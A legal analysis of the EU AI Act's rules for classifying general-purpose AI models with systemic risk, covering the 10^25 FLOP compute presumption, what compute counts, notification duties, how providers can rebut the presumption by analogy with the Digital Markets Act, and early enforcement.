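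Article 51(1)(a) depends on capabilities alone, so safety results cannot keep a model out of the upper tier or bring it in automatically. Safety benchmarks fit better into the Commission's individual decisions under Article 51(1)(b), where "an impact equivalent" to that of the most capable models can be enough. An automatic trigger based on harmful tendencies would require an amendment to the Act.

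Popular public benchmarks cannot fill this role either. Prandi and colleagues examined 194,955 questions from six of them, including MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of difficult expert questions). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions by the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the code of practice, after checking its judgements against 597 questions labelled by experts. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Only 5 concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned offensive hacking. More than 100,000 concerned the tendency to hallucinate, mostly because, under their method, a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a possible hallucination.

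The finding does not directly apply to the six tests proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues, because none of them was in the sample. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out benchmarks of pure coding and mathematical skill. MLE-Bench, which has agents do machine-learning engineering, is relevant to the ability to carry out AI research, and SWE-bench tests some of the skills an autonomous agent needs. However, the proposed set contains no direct test of evading oversight or of self-replication, and the demonstration with 33 models used neither MLE-Bench nor SWE-bench.

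This gap is tolerable for the comparison in Article 3(64), since a model can be among the most advanced whether or not anyone has tested it for self-replication. It is more serious for Recital 111, under which benchmarks are supposed to predict systemic risk as well as capability. A regulator could meet both needs by using a broad capability index to decide which models belong in the upper tier and reserving the dangerous-capability tests for the risk assessments that follow. The Commission would then have to notice any dangerous model with an unremarkable overall score and classify it individually.

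## The 10^25 FLOP presumption and what it does in law

There are no official benchmarks so far, so the only number the Act attaches to the capability test in Article 51(1)(a) is an amount of training compute. Under Article 51(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption makes the test far easier to apply to large models but does not replace it.

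### What the presumption changes

A legal presumption lets a court or authority treat one fact as true once it has established another that is easier to prove. Many countries presume, for example, that a married woman's husband is the father of her child. If the presumption is rebuttable, it holds only until someone produces good enough evidence against it, such as a DNA test.

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to prove that the model matches the most advanced models, and defend its choice of which models to compare it with, which tests to use and how close counts as a match. Above the threshold, it only has to establish the training compute, which is easier to prove. In its guidelines, the Commission takes the view that the provider must then supply the evidence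 against the presumption.

Article 52(2) lets the provider offer a rebuttal when it notifies the Commission. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likens this to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large platforms argue that they should not count as "gatekeepers". The paper suggests that the legislators may have allowed a rebuttal because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

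The presumption shifts the burden of proof but does not change the definition of high-impact capabilities. If a provider contests it, the question is still whether the model matches the most advanced models. A mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP does not meet that test, even though it is presumed to. The Act contains no reverse presumption that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or less lacks high-impact capabilities.

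In the introduction to its guidelines, the Commission writes, slightly imprecisely, that models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold are presumed to have systemic risk. Under Article 51(2), they are presumed only to have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(1) then classifies models with those capabilities as having systemic risk.

### Four combinations of compute and capability

The table shows a model's legal position depending on whether its training compute is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

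| Training compute | Matches the frontier? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Upper tier. The presumption is correct, and the provider must notify the Commission. |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No | Treated as upper tier until the Commission accepts the provider's evidence. The provider must notify. |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | Yes | Upper tier automatically, but the Commission has to prove the capabilities. Whether the provider must notify is disputable. |
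| 10^25 FLOP or less | No | First tier only, unless the Commission designates the model individually. |

Mistakes made by the compute threshold are easier to correct when it wrongly includes a model than when it misses one. The provider of an unremarkable model trained above the threshold has to spend money complying with duties meant for more capable models while it contests the classification, but the Commission knows about the model and can correct the mistake. If a model trained below the threshold matches the most capable models, the Commission may not know that there is a mistake to correct.

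### Frontier models below the threshold

This last case became a practical concern in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that it said it had trained cheaply. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes a Commission spokesperson who acknowledged that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

A general-purpose model with such capabilities belongs in the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a), whatever its training compute, and the duties apply at once. But the European Commission describes the duty to notify more narrowly. In its guidelines, a provider must notify when its model meets "a requirement leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities. Two footnotes add that only two such requirements exist until the Commission adopts a delegated act. One is the compute threshold. The other concerns companies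 that modify someone else's high-impact model using more than a third of the original training compute. (The footnotes cite paragraph 60 for this rule, which is actually in paragraph 63.)

On this reading, a developer whose model reaches the frontier with 6 × 10^24 FLOP owes all the upper-tier duties but doesn't have to tell anyone. It may not realise that it owes them, because it would have to know which models count as the most advanced and how closely its own must match them. If it released the model under an open-source licence, it also loses its exemption from the documentation duties.

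The wording of Article 52(1) is broader. It requires notification within two weeks when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, whether or not the law presumes the model to have them. The drafting history supports this reading. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from that November, already attached notification to the classification conditions and put the compute presumption in a separate paragraph.

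The Commission has practical reasons for its narrower reading. A provider can count operations and know when the two weeks begin, but nobody can identify the day on which a model matches the most advanced models. Article 52(1) requires the provider to submit the information needed to show that its model meets the requirement, which is simple for compute but hard for a comparison without official benchmarks. The Commission also cites Recital 112, which explains that developers allocate compute in advance and so know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. However, Article 52(1) attaches the duty to capability, and a recital about compute cannot remove it.

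The guidelines are not consistent on this point either. In a later passage on designation, the European Commission writes that a provider breaches Article 52(1) if its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) and the provider fails to notify the Commission. The Commission may then designate the model and fine the provider. The passage makes no exception for models below the threshold.

The upper-tier duties can apply retroactively. Suppose the 6 × 10^24 model goes on sale in March and the Commission discovers in September that it matched the frontier from the start. If the Commission designates it for failure to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider has been in breach for months. If the Commission designates it under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. A provider facing a fine for not notifying could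 cite the footnotes in its defence, which would at least make negligence harder to show. The footnotes would help less against a fine for neglecting the upper-tier duties.

If another company modifies the same model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of the original compute, the combined total is 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. Yet under the guidelines' rule on modifications, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the second company must notify the Commission although the original developer need not. The second company may have no way of knowing that it must notify, since nobody has announced that the original model belongs in the upper tier.

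The Commission could close much of this gap by adopting official benchmarks in a delegated act, because the footnotes apply only while no such act exists. A score at or above a published cut-off could then trigger notification as clearly as compute does. Until then, a developer whose small model performs as well as the leading models would be safer notifying, since the text of the Act better supports the broader duty.

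### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which covers more than the main training run. Under Recital 111, it includes compute used in activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (later training for particular tasks or behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission generalises this in the annex to its guidelines, where it says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

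The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has produced, counts if the data is not publicly accessible. The provider must include the compute for samples it discarded. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. If it builds a model by combining the parameters of existing models, the compute that produced those parameters also counts.

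The provider can leave out the compute for safety tests, for research that only teaches its staff something, and for auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since this may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

These rules can determine whether the presumption applies to a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 5 × 10^23 for fine-tuning and 1.6 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer had used the same amount of public synthetic data instead, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, although the model might be equally good.

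The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The compute that went into the stronger model does not count, so a distilled model can inherit some of the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own total stays far below 10^25. Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) had already named distillation as one reason why compute is an unreliable guide. But if the stronger model's compute counted in full, even a tiny model distilled from a frontier model would exceed the threshold.

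Providers may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Even if the estimate is below the threshold, the Commission expects providers to keep monitoring compute through the rest of training and the model's entire lifecycle. A later update could push the model over the threshold, although Recital 111 refers only to compute used before deployment.

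### Where the number came from

The figure of 10^25 emerged in the last days of the negotiations between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on large AI models, Parliament wanted binding requirements for these models in late 2023, while France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation". Spain, which held the Council presidency, pushed for two tiers.

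To separate the two tiers, negotiators discussed compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A prominent paper by AI governance researchers had suggested 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 as an example of a level at which a model might be dangerous, and the United States had used the same number in an executive order that October.

The Spanish presidency's compromise of 28 November, published in a Council of the European Union note, also started with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It already contained the present definition of high-impact capabilities. It also had a second automatic route into the upper tier, for models whose reach gave them a significant impact on the internal market. The draft presumed such an impact once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

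By 7 December, negotiators had changed the text and provisionally agreed on automatic classification above 10^25 FLOP, according to a report relayed in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The number of business users was now one of the criteria for the AI Office's individual decisions, along with the number of parameters. The political agreement followed on 8 December.

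The November draft helps to explain two oddities in the final Act. Recital 111's remark about reach matches the draft's second automatic route, which Article 51 no longer has. Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change the number, uses the plural "thresholds", which made sense when the article contained one figure for compute and another for users. The plural is therefore more likely to be the result of careless editing than of a plan to add cut-offs to the capability test, though Recital 111 shows that the legislators did expect benchmarks as well.

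The most likely reason for lowering the number is that 10^26 would have covered no models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission indicated at a briefing after the deal that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. The Commission did not say which existing models qualified and left companies to assess their own.

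Observers at the time could name very few models above 10^25 FLOP. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that, according to experts, GPT-4 was the only one. Hacker (2023), in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, listed GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models". Neither source had official figures to rely on, since OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Even so, the threshold seems to have separated the leading models of December 2023 from the rest, as a presumption about "the most advanced" models should.

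Hacker nevertheless considered the threshold too high. He wanted 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, because models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks. That supports regulating a certain level of danger, but it does not show that those models matched GPT-4, so it fits poorly with the comparison in Article 3(64).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, to help define the models they cover.

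### Why compute rather than users or parameters

A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM proposed that the upper tier should instead depend on a model's demonstrated impact on society. Possible measures included the number of paying customers, downstream applications, users or queries. The researchers argued that impact is what justifies government scrutiny, but they could not say what level of impact would be appropriate, partly because developers disclosed so little about how people used their models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* suggested combining compute with the numbers of end users and business users. The alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, wanted to regulate only models that dominate the market.

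User numbers are poorly suited to a law that requires safety work before release, because nobody knows them until the model is on the market. Google added that they change over time and are hard to count when many other companies build the model into their products. They are also a weak guide to danger, since an attacker will look for a useful model whether or not it is popular. Google had an interest in avoiding such criteria, but these objections are sound.

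The number of parameters is known in advance, but it doesn't reflect how much data a model learned from. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A model a tenth of the size, trained on 18 trillion tokens, needs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would probably be much better. The European Commission, explaining its lower threshold for general-purpose models, also notes that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single number.

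Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. Such tests would have been closer to the definition of high-impact capabilities than any count of operations. But Google conceded that suitable tests were not yet established, and in December 2023 the negotiators needed a measure providers could apply immediately. They put a compute threshold in the Act and left benchmarks to the Commission.

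### The case for compute as a proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but should not rely on it to decide what safety measures a model needs. Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which gives four reasons for using compute. Each reason has a weakness that the study largely acknowledges.

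**Compute correlates with capability.** Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts the next token. In data on 231 language models that the study reproduces, models trained with more compute clearly tend to predict better. When developers have found more efficient methods, they have usually used the savings to train even stronger models, so the leading developers have also been among the largest users of compute.

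Google objected that the relationship between compute and capability holds only if the architecture, training method and data stay the same, and these keep changing. The correlation is also weaker for individual skills than for average performance. Training after the main run can greatly improve a particular skill with little compute, and models that reason at length gain ability from compute used after training, which the threshold ignores. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used about 20% of its compute on the later stages of training, as a sign that the old pattern is changing. Google also pointed out that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer tests its model and cleans its data. This is true but less relevant to Article 51(2), which presumes a level of capability regardless of how carefully the developer worked.

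**Providers know the training compute before training starts.** They can calculate it from their plans, whereas no benchmark can test a model that does not exist yet. But the Commission can learn from an early notification only that a large model is coming, not what it will be able to do. Erben and colleagues concede that information from this stage may be of limited use in assessing risk.

**Outsiders can check it.** A regulator can look for discrepancies between an estimate based on chips and one based on parameters and data. Cloud companies that rent out chips also hold records that could reveal the size of a training run without exposing the model. However, the study considers it unclear whether the AI Act gives the authorities access to those records, and expects comprehensive verification to be difficult without new laws or international agreements. It also suggests investigating models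 that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have under-reported or found a better method. The Commission would be interested even if the report was honest, because the model would be the kind of small frontier model that the notification rules miss.

**Compute tracks cost.** Large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold puts the heaviest duties on the developers with the most money and spares universities and small companies. But the cost of a fixed number of operations falls as chips improve. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and a chip that did twice the work for the same price would cut the cost to $7 million. The threshold therefore reaches poorer developers over time unless the Commission raises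 it. Cost also gives little guidance on where to set the threshold. Hacker cites an estimate that compliance would add only about 1% to the development costs of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the current threshold.

Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is still the best measure available before deployment because the alternatives do worse on these four points. This conclusion supports using compute to decide which providers must notify the Commission and bear the burden of proof. It does not support assuming that a model below 10^25 FLOP is harmless or behind the frontier, and Article 51(2) does not make that assumption.

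## How the Commission applies the test and how a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can still argue that the model does not belong in the upper tier. Article 52(2) allows this only when the provider notifies the European Commission. The Commission explains how it will handle such arguments in its July 2025 guidelines.

### Two grounds for a rebuttal

Under Article 52(2), the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, although it meets the requirement for classification, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Read literally, this lets a provider argue that a model as capable as the best presents no systemic risks, but not that its model is less capable than the best.

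The Commission avoids this result by reasoning that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present them. A provider can therefore succeed by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models. This reading is generous to providers, but without it they could hardly rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

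In theory, a provider can also argue that its frontier model poses no systemic risk. The Commission gives no example of a model that would qualify, and it rules out the argument providers are most likely to make, that their safeguards keep the risk under control. It is hard to think of a general-purpose model that matches the most capable ones and is inherently harmless, so nearly every serious rebuttal will be about capability.

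### From notification to decision

The provider must file its arguments with the notification, which is often due before there is a model to test. The notification must give the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it.

A provider contesting the classification should add what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If it has no results yet, it can forecast them with a scaling analysis, which involves training several small models, measuring how their scores rise with compute and extending the trend. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to submit technical details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques and how the data was prepared. These details help the Commission judge a forecast, since a new training technique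 could make a model perform much better than the trend among its predecessors would suggest.

The Commission then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, which can disadvantage a provider with a slow project. If the provider forecasts that its model will match today's leading models when it is released in eight months, the rebuttal fails, even though the leading models will probably be more advanced by then.

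The Commission will also consider how strongly the model's training compute suggests that it is at the frontier, and how far that compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts from a better position than one whose model used 10^26. This makes sense for a model that nobody can test yet. Once there are reliable test results, compute should matter much less, because it was only a proxy for them. It can still be a reason to recheck a low score, since a weak result after a very large training run may mean the testing was poor.

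If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, give the provider access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision.

### What acceptance and rejection change

The upper-tier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms the model's status, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. Under the guidelines, a provider that stops its risk assessments while it waits is therefore in breach even if the Commission later accepts its arguments.

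That last point is open to challenge. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal on grounds of capability, it accepts that the model did not match the frontier at the time of notification, so the presumption behind the interim duties was wrong. A provider fined for breaching those duties could argue that it never owed them. The Commission's stricter view at least removes the incentive to file a hopeless rebuttal to gain time.

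After the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Further training that brought the model close to the leading models would be a substantial change. After a new notification, the Commission can reverse its acceptance. Acceptance also does not prevent the Commission from designating the model individually under Annex XIII.

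### The standard of proof in the Digital Markets Act

For a rebuttal based on capability, the Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It takes this phrase from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the law on gatekeepers. It also repeats that law's recital on the burden of proof almost word for word, keeping the plural "thresholds" although the compute presumption has only one.

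The Digital Markets Act presumes, for instance, that a service is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The leading case on rebutting its presumptions is the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance, which owns TikTok and had 125 million end users for it in the EU in 2022, accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments without opening a market investigation, the in-depth inquiry the law provides for stronger cases, and the Court upheld the decision.

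The Court required a company's arguments to call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". The company does not have to refute the presumption conclusively, but it must do more than raise doubts or offer prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that looks sufficient until someone examines it.

The Court also held that arguments need not be expressed in figures, as long as they relate directly to the presumption. By analogy, an AI provider could explain in words why a training run went wrong, alongside its benchmark scores. Arguments about the cost of compliance or the model's benefits for European customers would not meet this condition, even if supported by good figures.

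ByteDance also argued, unsuccessfully, that its market value, one of the measures behind the presumption, came mainly from China. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Court considered the origin of the value irrelevant, because the threshold makes no geographical distinction and the company could use the money in Europe. ByteDance could have shown that specific barriers prevented this, but it produced no evidence of any. A provider would make a similar mistake by arguing only that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is outdated. It has to show that its own model is less capable than the compute suggests.

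ByteDance has appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*, 2026). In October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. According to Schrepel's *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026), Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard and restates it as a requirement for "genuinely compelling" arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

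The two laws differ in ways that make the comparison less secure than the shared vocabulary suggests.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The company is a gatekeeper | The model has high-impact capabilities |
| Basis | Company size and user numbers | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| "Exceptionally" | In the law | In the law |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the guidelines |
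| If the arguments are strong | Acceptance or a market investigation | Acceptance |
| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days | None |

The General Court inferred its high standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", and Schrepel notes that Biondi called the General Court's use of that word "unfortunate". If the standard depends mainly on "manifestly", a provider can argue that the Commission has imported the standard into the AI Act without authority from the legislators. The Commission could reply that Article 52(2) requires the provider "to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which sounds at least as strict as calling a presumption into question. No court has decided whether the standard applies under the AI Act.

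The AI Act has no second stage for investigating a rebuttal, and this may matter more in practice. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company with strong but incomplete evidence can still win after an in-depth investigation. Biondi even thinks the Commission must open one once the company's arguments meet the standard. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request more information or test the model itself, but it does not have to do either before rejecting a rebuttal.

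The demand for early evidence is also harder on AI providers than it was on ByteDance, which could describe a service that had existed for years. Biondi would require companies to submit all their rebuttal material with the notification, but a provider that notifies before training has only forecasts. If the finished model turns out much worse than expected, the guidelines provide no clear opportunity to submit the real results. The Commission should accept them anyway, since final scores are far better evidence of what the model can do.

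Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum on constitutional law, describes the reversed burden and the high standard in the ByteDance case as a limitation of the rights of defence. But companies can meet the standard. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its internet browser outright. According to Wolters Kluwer, every company that reached the investigation stage kept its service out of the law's scope, including Apple with iMessage and Microsoft with Bing and Edge.

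Microsoft Edge had met the threshold for user numbers. The rival browser maker Opera sued to overturn the decision not to label Edge a gatekeeper, and the General Court dismissed its case on 2 September 2026, as Stanciuc reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026). A competitor may likewise challenge an AI provider's successful rebuttal in court.

### An example from late 2026

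Suppose a provider is training a language model with 200 billion active parameters. It planned to use 7.5 trillion tokens, which would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. In November 2026, with that training complete, it decides to continue to 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider now knows that the model will cross the threshold and has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can't avoid this obligation by disputing the estimate, because even with the 30% error that the guidelines allow, the total would be between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

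It can, however, test the current model, which scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The provider's smaller trial models gained about six points for every tenfold increase in compute. The extra training multiplies compute by 2.2, about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the provider forecasts a two-point gain, to 28.

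Its filing would contain the compute estimate, the current scores, the forecast and its supporting data, and the technical details that the Commission recommends. A careful provider would also test its model and several leading ones with the same tools and token limits, so that nobody could attribute the gap to a poor setup. It would report each subject separately, because an average of 28 could hide an ability, such as finding software flaws, in which the model equals the leaders.

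The Commission would weigh the compute against the provider, but not heavily, because twice the threshold is a modest excess, roughly the outside estimate for GPT-4. The scores are much stronger evidence. The twentieth model on the November leaderboard had 32 points, so this model would fall outside even a very broad reference set, even if its forecast score were three points too low.

The filing is weakest on what happens after the main training run. Training a model to reason at length can add a lot of ability for little compute, and a trend based on models without such training would not reflect that gain. The provider should therefore disclose its plans and forecast the score of the version it intends to sell. The Commission would then have little reason to reject the rebuttal, and the provider's duty to notify the Commission of substantial changes would cover an unexpected jump in ability.

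A model that scored 55 would be a much harder case, because it would trail the leader by 15% but still rank in the top ten. The provider could prove its score beyond doubt and still fail to rebut the presumption, because the dispute would be about which models count as the most advanced. That is a question of law, on which the provider bears no burden of proof and the Court of Justice makes the final ruling. But the Commission decides first, and an argument that works only under a narrow reading of "most advanced" does not "manifestly" undermine the presumption. Until the Commission adopts official benchmarks, this uncertainty disadvantages providers in the middle of the field.

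### When the frontier overtakes a classified model

A more common problem may be that a model belonged to the upper tier at release but has since fallen behind. Suppose a provider notified the Commission of a leading model in August 2025 and released it in September. The provider had no grounds for a rebuttal at the time. By late 2026, dozens of models are better, but the provider has no obvious way to get its model out of the class.

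Under Article 52(2), a provider can rebut the presumption only when it notifies the Commission. Updating the model later does not give the provider another chance, because the Commission still regards it as the same model. Article 52(5) allows reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. Their providers can apply six months after the designation, with "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal.

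This leaves the provider of an automatically classified model worse off than the provider of a designated one, for no good reason. Reassessment is meant for new facts such as a model being overtaken. The Digital Markets Act, from which the Commission borrowed much else, lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to reconsider its designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially.

The provider could instead rely on the present tense of Article 51(1)(a) and argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities. This argument is fairly strong for a model that reached the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP, because its status depends only on its capabilities. The presumption still applies to a model trained with more compute than that, because its training compute never falls. The provider of such a model could argue that it may rebut a presumption whenever the Commission relies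 on it, for instance in proceedings over a fine. But the provider would first have to stop complying and risk the fine, which few companies would do to save the cost of keeping an old model compliant.

The presumption may be easier to rebut for older models. The grace period for models released before August 2025 seems to cover the notification. If so, the provider of a frontier model released in June 2025 could notify the Commission in July 2027 and attach a rebuttal. The Commission would then compare a two-year-old model with the frontier of 2027, and the rebuttal should succeed easily. The provider of a model released in September 2025 could not delay its notification in this way.

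The Commission could solve the problem without new legislation. It could announce in revised guidelines that it will consider late rebuttals based on new facts, or raise the compute threshold by delegated act, which would end the presumption for every model below the new threshold. In the meantime, the burden on an overtaken model may shrink by itself. The guidelines call for measures proportionate to the systemic risks, and a model that adds little to what newer ones can do may need only light monitoring. Lighter monitoring does not help an open-source developer much, because the developer also loses its exemption from the documentation duties for as long as its model stays in the class.

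### Companies that modify a classified model

The one-third threshold for companies that adapt someone else's model is only a rule of thumb for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change affects the risks. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

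Many modifiers do not know how much compute the original model took to train. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission sets their threshold for becoming a provider at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models with systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify such a model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is a third of that, about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and it does not become a provider. It does become one if it can neither find nor estimate the figure, because the lower threshold then applies.

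Only the guidelines presume that the modified model, like the original, then has high-impact capabilities. The Act bases its presumption only on a model's total training compute, so a company whose modified model stays below 10^25 FLOP in total could question whether the Commission can add a second presumption in a non-binding document.

The company modifying the model can also file a rebuttal with its notification, and the Commission would compare the modified model with the most advanced models at that time. A model that newer ones have surpassed can therefore get a new assessment if another company heavily retrains it, but not if its own developer does. The Commission believes that few modifications are currently large enough for the rule to apply.

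### Practice since August 2026

The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines, but it does not appear to have published any decision accepting or rejecting one. Providers may not have tried to rebut the presumption, or the cases may have ended in confidential talks. A developer that markets its model as one of the best also has a commercial reason not to argue the opposite in writing.

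Most contact between the AI Office and providers has been informal so far. The European Commission reports that the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. The Commission planned to continue these talks after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify them.

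The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office must therefore have some view of which providers have such models, even without published decisions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria.

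The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. He said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was talking about models whose place in the upper tier nobody seriously disputes, so his remarks are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a borderline case.

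The guidelines seem unchanged. The Commission has promised to review them when practical experience or technological developments require it, but its official page for the guidelines listed only the version of 18 July 2025 when last archived, in May 2026.

Checking a contested rebuttal would take a lot of work, because the Commission would have to test the provider's model and several leading ones under the same conditions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI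 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a tool for whistleblowers to report violations confidentially. An employee who knew that a provider had deliberately tested its model badly could use the tool to alert the AI Office, which might otherwise have to rely largely on the provider's figures.

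## Where the number and the frontier come apart

The compute presumption can cover models that exceed 10^25 FLOP without being near the frontier, and it can miss models that match the frontier with less compute. The number of rebuttals the Commission may have to check depends on how many models are in the first group. Larger training budgets keep pushing ordinary models over the threshold, while better training methods produce strong models below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but miss more of the strong ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

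### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI searched developers' releases, benchmark rankings and download figures for models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. By mid-2025 it had found 33 and could not rule out another 22. It counts each large training run once, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B do not add to the total.

Most of the estimates are rough, because few developers publish what an outsider needs to calculate compute. Epoch rates 9 of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. The speculative group includes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Inflection-2's developer reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for Epoch's list, but the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25.

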